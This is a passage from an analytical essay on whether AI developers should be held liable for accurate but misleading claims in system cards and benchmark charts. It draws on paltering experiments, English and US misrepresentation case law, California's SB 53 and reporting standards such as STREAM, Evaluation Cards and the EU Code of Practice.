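|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

A true answer that misled the sellers cost them about as much as a false one, and they resented it about as much. The differences between the two kinds of answer were not statistically significant.

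Palterers see things differently. In a study of 258 people, those who imagined paltering about a car gave themselves 3.42 out of 7 for ethics, while those who imagined being the buyer and finding out gave the seller 2.49. The researchers then had 98 pairs negotiate by online chat. Buyers with instructions to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, and the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. This second result is weaker than it looks. Buyers with instructions to be honest also rated themselves well above the sellers' rating, at 6.1 against 4.6, so some of the gap has nothing to do with paltering. (A fifth of these supposedly honest buyers paltered anyway.)

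In the last experiment, 255 people judged their own true but misleading statements more harshly when the buyer had asked a direct question (2.74) than when the buyer hadn't (3.41). Organ's silence also looks worse because he had been asked a direct question.

It's best to set aside one figure from this research, which the case for a broad rule doesn't need. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations. Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the authors, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after finding misconduct in other research, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors state in Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, part of a project to establish who collected the data for Gino's joint papers, that the survey is the only study here for which she was involved in collecting data. The fourth doesn't know.

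Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2025) have since separately found the same preference in *Deceptive Communication*. One player saw where a wheel had stopped and sent a message to another, who then guessed the colour. The sender earned £2 if the guess was red and £1 if it was blue. According to Warwick Business School's account of the experiments, which involved 3,615 people, 46% of senders would lie outright when the wheel stopped on blue, but 56% would send the true but useless message that red was more likely than blue. Selective facts can also be as persuasive as falsehoods. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) showed people news articles that were either false or accurate but one-sided, and the false articles changed opinions no more than the one-sided ones.

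Defenders of a broad rule can argue from this evidence that listeners can lose as much from a half-truth as from a lie, and that the speaker's conscience is a poor safeguard. But the experiments involved fairly blatant palters, usually in reply to a direct question. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the misleading words themselves and always revealed the deception afterwards, while in real life it may go undiscovered. Nobody has shown that people react the same way to a slightly flattering chart in a long technical document.

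### Why half-truths pay

Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, explain the economics of misleading claims with three imaginary advertisements for a cholesterol pill. An honest one, giving the modest average results, adds $1 million to profits. The second is a half-truth that describes two real patients who did extraordinarily well. It adds $5 million but carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, so it is worth $4.5 million on average. An outright lie adds $7 million but carries an 80% chance of a $10 million fine, for an average loss of $1 million. The half-truth is therefore the company's most profitable choice on average. At those odds, the honest advertisement would be more profitable only if the fine for the half-truth exceeded $40 million.

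The figures are invented, but regulators have dealt with real cases like this. In 1985 an American appeals court held that a tobacco company had deceived smokers by advertising a cigarette as having one milligram of tar. The figure was accurate when a machine smoked the cigarette, but not when a person did. This is probably the closest precedent for a benchmark score. It also shows that American law is narrower in some areas than in others, since consumer-protection cases like this one depend on what ordinary buyers will believe.

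### A test for system cards

Allenbach and Zeckhauser would punish a half-truth only if it would mislead a high percentage of reasonable people and cause a consequential loss. They admit that courts would find this test hard to apply. A developer drafting a system card has an easier job, because it can change the draft. Suppose a card states, under the heading "Languages", that native speakers of 30 languages gave the model's answers an average of 4.3 out of 5. The developer could check this claim in five steps.

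1. Write down what the card says, including the heading and any chart beside the claim. Here it gives one average for 30 languages.
2. Work out what the intended reader will take it to mean. A company choosing a model for its customer-service desk will probably conclude that the model is good in nearly all of the 30.
3. List the relevant facts that the developer knows and the card leaves out. In this case, the average was 4.9 in 24 of the languages and 1.9 in the other six, including Swahili.
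4. Decide whether adding those facts would materially change the meaning in step 2. It would, because a company with customers in Kenya might well choose another model.
5. If so, add the missing facts, narrow the claim or withdraw it. The developer could publish the six low scores, claim good results only in 24 named languages, or delete the sentence.

The second step is the hardest, but a developer could show the draft to a few potential customers and ask what they concluded. The fourth step sets a lower threshold than Lord Cairns's "absolutely false" and is closer to Halsbury's "false impression". A developer that follows it should therefore be safe under either version of the rule. A claim that fails the test does not automatically make the developer liable, because a claimant would still have to prove the other elements of misrepresentation.

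Adding facts is not always the best way to correct a misleading statement, and a narrower claim is often clearer. Allenbach and Zeckhauser point out that share prospectuses already list so many risks that investors pay too little attention to the serious ones. A system card with forty qualifications after each claim would have the same fault.

The duty in this test arises only from what the developer has chosen to say. If the card did not mention languages at all, the developer would not have to publish the Swahili score, however useful it might be in Kenya. Nor would the claim about 24 named languages normally create a duty to discuss the other six. The developer could even state that it had tested six more languages and was withholding the results, since readers who know that something is missing can allow for it. Defenders of the rule regard this as a strength, because developers can keep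 their secrets and take on the duty only through claims they choose to make.

The third step covers only facts that the developer knows, which gives developers an incentive not to find out. Allenbach and Zeckhauser describe landlords who avoid testing for lead because a bad result would force them to act. A developer that wants to claim success in 30 languages likewise has a reason not to test Swahili too closely. A general duty to publish every result would make this worse, because under the conditional rule a developer can run the test, get a bad result and claim less. Deliberately avoiding the truth is also no defence to a claim for deceit.

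### How far a system card resembles a prospectus

The cases behind the rule, including *R v Kylsant*, mostly concerned prospectuses. A system card resembles a prospectus in the ways that matter most to Langevoort's argument. The party that writes either document has the information and an interest in the outcome, and the readers have to act on the document but mostly cannot check it.

Some developers now write both system cards and prospectuses. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, registers shares for sale to the American public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it gives little space to the risks to people other than investors. He writes that railway manias produced the prospectus and that AI needs a second one for the public. It seems odd to protect a person who buys a few shares in a developer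 from half-truths while giving less protection to a hospital that depends on its model.

But the analogy is weaker for models already on sale, because anyone can test them, whereas Twiss could hardly have inspected a mine in Venezuela before buying his shares. Outsiders can therefore catch some misleading scores without help from the law. They cannot check tests on unreleased versions or results that the developer has kept to itself, so the analogy is much stronger there.

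Investors also have remedies that customers may lack. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that American companies can exclude warranties made in their marketing materials "almost effortlessly" with a standard clause saying the written contract is the whole agreement. English law is stricter. Under section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business can exclude liability for misrepresentation only if the term is reasonable, and it can't exclude liability for its own fraud. Even so, a large customer with good lawyers may have signed away its claim.

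People who read a prospectus mostly want to know whether they will make money. Those who read a system card may care about price, coding, privacy or human extinction, and they will not all form the same impression. Even a prospectus can leave readers with different impressions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, stressed that the filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it closely and thought it played down the danger "quite a lot". Both descriptions may be fair. If so, a judge would struggle to name a single impression left by the whole document, and would do better to apply the test to particular claims.

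## The case for punishing only false statements and breaches of stated duties

If careful readers can disagree about the impression a document leaves, it may be better not to make anyone liable for impressions. Under a narrow rule, a court would ask only whether the developer said something false or left out something a law specifically required it to disclose. Two recent US Supreme Court decisions give this view limited support.

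### A fuel with too much sulphur

The better known of the two is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil and other liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining. Its share price then fell by about 41%.

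Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5. Another regulation, Item 303, requires listed companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenues. An appeals court accepted that breaking Item 303 could amount to fraud even if the omission did not make anything else the company had said misleading.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. Rule 10b-5 covers omissions only if they make the "statements made" misleading, so an investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Congress went further in Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the documents companies register before selling shares. It also makes companies liable for leaving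 out a fact "required to be stated therein". Those words would be redundant if every breach of a disclosure rule were already a half-truth. The Court added that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, could still punish breaches of Item 303. The ruling therefore left pure omissions to the laws that create a duty to disclose.

Langevoort finds this reasoning weak. The officials who wrote Rule 10b-5 hurriedly adapted it from a different section of the 1933 Act, so the words they left out reveal little about what they intended. He also points out that the SEC must prove fraud to impose the two higher of its three tiers of civil penalty.

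Either way, the Supreme Court kept liability for half-truths. When the case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the judges dismissed the pure-omission claim but revived the half-truth claims (*Moab Partners, L.P. v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation*, 2024). The investors were still resisting dismissal in February 2025, according to *Macquarie Investors Fight To Keep Stock-Drop Suit Alive* (Perera, 2025). The real dispute is over how readily judges should find a half-truth, and the Supreme Court declined in a footnote to say when a statement is misleading in this way.

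### A loan of $110,000

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) goes further. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, a federal agency billed him for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed the bill, saying he had borrowed $110,000, which was true but left out the other two loans. A jury convicted him of making a "false statement" to influence the agency, and the lower courts held that a misleading statement was enough to convict.

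The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute, which prohibits false statements, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a misleading statement can be true, and a true statement is not false. He noted that many other statutes prohibit "false or misleading" statements, so Congress must have had a reason for using only "false" in this one. This is almost the reverse of *R v Kylsant*, in which the judges called an accurate but misleading prospectus false.

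Roberts accepted that a surgeon would not break this statute by telling a patient, "I've done a hundred of these surgeries", without mentioning that 99 of the patients died, because the statement is true even though it is misleading. An AI developer could similarly announce that its model had reviewed a hundred X-rays without mentioning that it had misread 99 of them.

Hardly anyone would want hospitals to buy software on those terms. But *Thompson* is about how to read a criminal statute that doesn't contain the word "misleading", and Roberts did not suggest that Congress should leave the word out of other laws. The decision is therefore good authority against reading "false" to include "misleading", but a weak argument about what AI developers should have to disclose. Defenders of a narrow disclosure rule have to rely on its practical advantages.

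### Knowing in advance what to add

Companies complain that they cannot predict which omissions a court will find misleading. SIFMA's *Amicus Brief on Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners L.P* (2023), which the securities industry's trade association filed with two business groups in support of Macquarie, explains that Item 303 requires managers to decide whether they know of a trend or an uncertainty, how likely it is to develop, and whether it would then have a material effect. If they guess wrong, investors may sue, and a jury may second-guess them. The brief adds that many companies settle even weak cases because fighting them costs so much. American securities class actions settled for a total of $4 billion in 2022, an average of $38 million each.

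A developer with a benchmark score has a similar problem. The reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the harness, the cost per task and the date of the test will each matter to some customers. If the law punished only false statements, the developer would only need to check that the number and its label were accurate before publishing.

However, Item 303 is hard to apply largely because it requires predictions, whereas a developer doesn't have to predict how many attempts its model had on a benchmark. The developer may not know how readers will interpret the score, but it can show a draft to a few of them and ask.

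A narrow rule doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked him, "did you borrow $269,000?" The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that at least some context matters in deciding whether a statement is false. If the question a speaker is answering can make a true sentence false, the heading above a benchmark chart presumably can too.

Even clear rules can frighten people. Early versions of SB 1047, a previous California AI safety bill, would have exposed developers to perjury charges, which require a person to state something they know to be false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says the startup investor Y Combinator nevertheless promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

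The cost of litigation is a more serious objection in America than in England. SIFMA itself cites a finding that class actions are far more expensive and numerous in the United States than in Europe. English law already protects many honest developers from damages, since deceit requires dishonesty and the Misrepresentation Act 1967 allows a defence of reasonable belief. Uncertainty is a better reason to keep those protections than to call a misleading chart accurate.

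### Whether developers would say less

A duty that arises only when someone speaks gives them a reason to keep quiet. This could harm AI safety, because much of what outsiders know about the risks comes from developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that governance of the most advanced models rested largely on voluntary commitments before California passed SB 53 in 2025.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid the subject, because a company worried about liability would be safest if its staff said nothing about it in interviews or blog posts. The commenter thought the problem would be worse when staff wanted to say something that went against prevailing opinion, as happened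 with COVID-19.

A defender of the law replied that the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and that it would probably be hard to prove in court that a statement was neither. The defender added that large developers can't go completely silent, because the law makes them publish summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter answered that nobody has to appear on a podcast, so developers still have an incentive to stay quiet there. Another participant remarked that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

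California's legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to worries about liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the good-faith exception among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Compulsory summaries may not guarantee much, though. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that a company could comply by saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Such a report would at least be informative, and few companies would want to publish it. But a developer that wanted to reveal as little as possible could probably write one that was almost as empty but more politely worded.

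The commenter is surely right that the incentive exists. It should be strongest for frank, speculative remarks that bring a company no commercial benefit, and much weaker for benchmark scores, which developers publish to win customers. Meta would still advertise a score of 75.4 even if it had to add that the max setting was not yet on sale. A voluntary safety test with an awkward result falls in between, since the developer can avoid explaining the result by not mentioning the test.

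It would help to know whether system cards grew or shrank as developers' legal exposure increased, but length alone would not settle the matter. Campsie and colleagues measured how long the cards are but did not track changes over time. A card can grow because a new model needs more tests, or because lawyers have added warnings, even as its frankest passages disappear. A better study would follow the same developers from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 until well afterwards, and compare their required disclosures with their voluntary ones. The LessWrong discussion began soon after the governor signed the law, too early for either side to have such evidence.

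### Readers who already discount the scores

True but misleading statements may fool nobody who matters. AI researchers know that developers choose flattering tests, just as investors know that companies prefer to report good news. In the Facebook case, the dissenting judge wrote that an investor who took the company's warning to mean no significant breach had happened "wasn't acting so reasonably". Langevoort notes that financial analysts can question a company's managers on a conference call after it files its results, and that share prices respond to the answers and even to the managers' tone of voice. AI experts can often do better by testing the model themselves.

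SIFMA adds that investors punish concealment even without litigation. When they discover that a company has withheld bad news, they mark down its shares in case there is more to come. A developer whose scores repeatedly turned out to be inflated would presumably lose credibility in the same way.

But readers can correct a flattering score only if they know how flattering it is. Suppose they subtract five points from every score that a developer reports about its own model. A developer that inflated its score by ten points still gains five, while one that reported a fair score loses five. The honest developer then has a reason to inflate its next score. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay the full price for a good one. A duty to state the settings would therefore help experts, who could work out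 the right discount for each score. The market can also punish an omission only if somebody discovers it, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

Many readers of benchmark scores are not experts, and expertise doesn't always help. SIFMA's brief quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who complained that he had often been unable to understand companies' public documents. English courts have their own approaches to experienced parties, but even a very experienced reader can't allow for a fact that only the developer knows.

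### Documents too long to inform

The last argument for a narrow rule, to which Buffett's complaint belongs, is that companies afraid of liability for omissions will disclose everything. The Washington Legal Foundation's general counsel warned in *WLF Asks Supreme Court to Reverse Second Circuit's Flawed Reading* (2023) that companies would have to "bury investors in an avalanche of trivial information". The metaphor comes from a 1976 Supreme Court decision.

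SIFMA cites a study of 25 large companies in which the section of the annual report now required by Item 303 grew from an average of three pages in 1972 to 12 in 1992 and 48 in 2011. It also cites a survey of more than 200 companies, 73% of which said that concern about possible litigation influenced their disclosures. Other research it cites found that when regulations led companies to disclose more, professional analysts took longer to make forecasts, disagreed more and were less accurate.

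These figures support a narrow rule less than they seem to. According to SIFMA, companies had understood for decades that Rule 10b-5 did not cover omissions under Item 303, until an appeals court held otherwise in 2015. The growth from three pages to 48 therefore happened before the decision SIFMA was attacking. The research on analysts concerns disclosures required by regulation, which a narrow rule depends on. If legislators can't rely on a general ban on misleading people, they will probably write longer lists of what companies must disclose. The figures also come from company filings, and the pattern may differ for system cards.

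SIFMA's complaint about lawyers is more persuasive. Item 303 is supposed to let investors see a company as its managers see it, and SIFMA predicts that fear of lawsuits will turn this account into "a pre-litigation document shaped largely by lawyers". Some of the most useful passages in a system card describe results that puzzled the researchers, and a nervous lawyer would probably cut these first. Qualifying a benchmark score is a much smaller matter, because it can take just a few words, such as "at max effort, not yet available".

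### What a benchmark chart could leave out

Suppose a developer publishes a chart headed "Coding performance" that accurately shows its new model scoring 80 on one benchmark and two rivals scoring 77 and 75. The chart omits that the developer tested its own model at a setting customers can't buy yet and tested the rivals at lower effort. It also leaves out two other coding benchmarks that the developer ran and lost.

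The table compares three possible rules. Some American judges follow roughly the middle one, under which a half-truth is unlawful only if the missing fact bears closely on a particular statement. The table assumes each omission is important enough to affect a reasonable buyer's decision.

| What the developer did | Only false statements and breaches of stated duties | Half-truths, read narrowly | Half-truths, read broadly |
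|---|---|---|---|
| Left out that customers can't buy the setting yet | Allowed | Doubtful | Not allowed if buyers would assume the score was for the product on sale |
| Left out that the rivals ran at lower effort | Allowed | Probably not allowed, because it affects the comparison shown | Not allowed if readers would assume similar settings |
| Left out the two benchmarks it lost | Allowed | Probably allowed, because the chart doesn't refer to them | Not allowed if readers would take the chart to show coding ability in general |
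| Added a false note that all the models ran at the same effort | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Left out a result that a law required it to publish | Not allowed | Not allowed, because of that law | Not allowed, because of that law |

The narrow and broad readings differ most over the two lost benchmarks. A supporter of the strictest rule could still address their omission by creating a specific duty. Langevoort discusses a similar proposal for company reports, under which executives would certify that, as far as they knew, they had left out nothing material that the rules required. A knowing omission would then make the certificate false. If a developer had to sign a statement that its chart included every coding benchmark it had run, leaving out the two losses would be a lie under any of the three rules. Without that requirement, the strictest rule would let the developer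 publish the chart as it stands.

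## The case for fixed reporting requirements

A certificate of completeness would help, but many people who study AI tests, mostly evaluation researchers and drafters of standards, want developers to report a fixed, more detailed list of facts with every result, whether or not leaving one out would mislead anybody. They want readers to be able to understand a score, compare it with others and ideally run the test again. They aren't arguing against the half-truth rule, and a developer could follow such a list and still be subject to the untrue-statement rule.

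*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and finds that poor documentation often makes it hard to trace who made a benchmark's dataset, when and how. It also describes the commercial pressure to score well. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

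### Evaluation Cards and the gaps in public reporting

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, aims to list what reports should include and to measure how much existing ones leave out. The researchers screened 748 papers on evaluating AI, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations from them. They also interviewed people who run or use evaluations (ten according to the abstract, 12 according to the body). The resulting framework covers a test from its design through its publication and later maintenance. The working version has 28 fields, limited to facts that are likely to appear in published documents. The researchers compute four "signals" for readers from the data they collect.

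| Signal | Question for the reader | What the card shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run this test again? | Missing settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | The share of the 28 fields that contain information |
| Provenance and risk | Who reported the score, and what are the benchmark's known risks? | Whether the source is the developer or an outsider, with any risk labels |
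| Comparability | Can I compare these scores? | Differences above a 5% threshold, and the settings that differed |

Fixed reporting requirements also replace each score's loose label with a full description, which would by itself prevent some half-truths. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes an accuracy of 0.994 on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as presented by Artificial Analysis.

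The researchers applied this system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. For tests of AI agents, the plan and the limits on the agent's work were always missing. The researchers also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%.

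The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of 28 fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the threshold.

These figures describe a database, though, not the original documents. The researchers filled it with automatic converters, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers, so it may well lack a temperature setting that a developer gave on page 90 of a system card. The completeness figure is also unreliable as a measure of the original documents, because many of the 28 fields come from separate descriptions of the benchmarks. The researchers had matched descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark has none.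 The true gaps are probably large, but 0.0% doesn't prove that developers never disclose their settings.

The project's guide for reporters, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, describes an undisclosed detail less carefully, as "a claim deliberately not made". A blank field can't show that anyone left it blank on purpose, and that intent would matter a great deal in a claim for deceit. The guide later gives better advice, to treat a blank as "not reported" rather than as a failure or a zero.

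### STREAM's 28 criteria

Evaluation Cards let developers leave fields blank. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter list in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and based the list partly on CONSORT, the checklist that medical researchers use to report clinical trials.

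| Category | Criteria | Examples of what the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test is about; which scores would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who or what graded the answers, and how |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | 3 | The exact model version; which safeguards were on; the techniques used |
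| Performance | 3 | The average or highest score; the margin of uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; how long staff had to study the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. A sample answer shows how much a developer can convey in a few sentences about a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. The imaginary developer registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability and that anything higher would call for more testing, so it can't change the threshold once it knows the score.

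Several of the criteria require a developer to disclose what it hasn't done. For example, a report must state whether anyone compared the automatic grader with human graders, so a developer that never checked has to say so. Developers can withhold hazardous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM also gives developers credit only for facts in the model report itself, not for facts they have published elsewhere. A link to a separate methods page, like the reference to an Act of Parliament in the *Derry v Peek* prospectus, would not count.

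### STREAM applied to three reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Judged on each report's best-documented test, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

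All three assessors helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people might score the reports differently. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time, so the totals may be out of date.

Their individual examples are more informative than the totals. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. A reader of the original chart could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of an expert. (One of the human scores came from a harder version of its test, so that comparison isn't quite fair.)

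In the o3 report, o3 appeared no better than an older model, o1, on a virology test, with both scoring 59%. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers, SecureBio, later ran both models in their recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI was not dishonest. Under STREAM, OpenAI would also have explained how an easier format might affect the result.

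No developer is known to have formally adopted STREAM. Its influence so far has been on researchers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that outsiders can't compare different companies' weapons tests. Other lists have appeared since, including VERSIO-AI, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes for academic studies of off-the-shelf models. It covers the model snapshot, date, access tier, reasoning effort, tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). The claim that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4 would have been much harder to misunderstand if the access tier and reasoning effort had appeared beside it.

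Governments are also writing guidance, but it tends to be about methods. The UK's AI Security Institute describes international work on making tests comparable, including their scoring criteria and the settings used to run the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

### What the EU's code asks for

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by the European Commission, contains the nearest thing to an official list. The code is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others must show this in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

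The code's basic list is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The items include:

- the model's name, versions, release date and licence;
- its architecture (in about 20 words) and its size;
- the kinds of input and output it handles, and their maximum size;
- its intended or prohibited uses;
- how the developer trained it (in about 400 words), and where the data came from;
- the time, computation and energy used in training.

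The form has no field for benchmark scores, so a developer could complete it without reporting any test results. It does ask for a "benchmarked" amount of computation, but that is how much computation the model uses to produce an answer, not how good the answer is.

The public may not see the form either, because the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages developers to consider publishing its contents. Companies that build products on the model automatically receive some of the items. They can ask for whatever else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and should normally get it within 14 days. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, receives its items only on request.

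The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the reporting of test results, but only for the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies. These companies must send the AI Office a report with "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as weapons or loss of control. They must explain how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and across model versions and settings. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show officials only flattering ones.

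The AI Office should normally have this report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish transparency reports. The most demanding of these lists therefore does little to directly help a customer choosing between two models.

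### The list and the rule on the same omissions

Suppose a developer's system card reports a virology test. The table compares STREAM and the EU's safety chapter with the untrue-statement rule, assuming that the test is relevant to a systemic risk and each missing fact is material.

| What the developer did | Fixed lists | Untrue-statement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the number of runs and the margin of uncertainty | Fails a STREAM criterion | Allowed, unless the card makes a chance difference look real |
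| Left out how human experts scored | Fails a STREAM criterion; the EU report must include it where applicable | Allowed, unless the card suggests that the model is below expert level |
| Ran another virology test, got a worrying result and didn't mention it | No effect on the STREAM score; the EU report must include it | Allowed, unless the result contradicts the impression the card gives |
| Put the methods in a separate document with a link | Fails the STREAM criteria concerned | Probably allowed if readers would find and understand them |
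| Reported every detail under a heading that the results don't support | Passes | Untrue if readers would believe the heading |

The first two rows show the main advantage of a list. Leaving out the experts' scores may be a pure omission, which the rule permits, and an outsider who wanted to complain would have to argue about what readers had assumed. With a list, the outsider only has to check whether the item is there. The developer also knows in advance what to include, which answers much of SIFMA's complaint about unpredictable liability.

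The wording of the list matters in the third row because STREAM applies only to the evaluations that a report describes. A developer can therefore raise its card's average by dropping a badly documented test. The EU's safety chapter closes that gap, at least for the AI Office, by covering all relevant results.

A general rule is needed for the case in the last row. Suppose a developer ran the virology test in both formats and reported every result, including the 59% for both models in the easy format and the rise from 35% to 44% in the hard one, but put the easy-format result in a large chart headed "No increase in virology ability" and the hard-format result in an appendix. The card would get full marks under STREAM for disclosing the formats, but Lord Halsbury would presumably have called it untrue.

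A list of required disclosures works only if its drafters foresaw how a report might mislead. Lord Kylsant's prospectus would have satisfied a checklist requiring average profits over ten years, reserves and dividends, but a checklist requiring each year's profit would have exposed the losses at once. Nobody drafting a list for AI today can know which figures will mislead readers in 2030.

Lists also strengthen the rule. If a developer announces that its card follows STREAM, readers have a reason to assume the card is complete, so it becomes much easier to argue that a missing item makes the card a half-truth.

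### Formal compliance

The usual objection to lists is that companies will tick the boxes and tell readers nothing. McCaslin and colleagues made avoiding "superficial compliance" one of their goals. They rejected vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, and preferred questions that are harder to answer with empty phrases, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independent had reviewed the answer key.

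Even so, a developer can answer the harmless questions and skip the revealing ones. A report that did the minimum on every criterion would get half marks, and so would one that answered half of them fully and ignored the rest. Readers could not tell from the total which half was missing. *Evaluation Cards* avoids letter grades and rankings for this kind of reason, but its website shows a badge such as "36%, 14/39 reported", and people will surely rank models by it.

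A good score on a reporting standard can itself mislead. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet STREAM, their transparency standard, even if its tests and conclusions are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A developer that advertised full marks on STREAM as a sign of safety would be telling a half-truth. Researchers call this practice "safetywashing".

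Some critics doubt that compulsory disclosure works. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, discuss the argument that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, who can make better use of them than shoppers can of nutrition labels. But their own survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face found practically no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its documentation covered safety and governance. This gives some reason to doubt their reply, since skilled users who relied heavily on that information would probably favour the models that provide it. However, the survey counted keywords, which is a crude way to measure documentation.

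### Making several documents agree

Chae and colleagues also accept that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they propose a card describing the model, a policy on acceptable uses and a licence that makes the policy legally binding. They argue that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain because the three documents would have to agree.

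The argument is plausible for claims about what a model is fit for. If a card recommended a model for medical advice while the policy banned medical use, a reader who compared them would see the contradiction. At present, though, there is often no policy to compare with the card. Of the 500 models, 99.6% had a card but only 21.2% had a use policy that the survey counted. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the cards don't refer to it and most of the licences are permissive ones that conflict with it. Alibaba hasn't fixed the inconsistency, so somebody would have to require the documents to agree and enforce that requirement.

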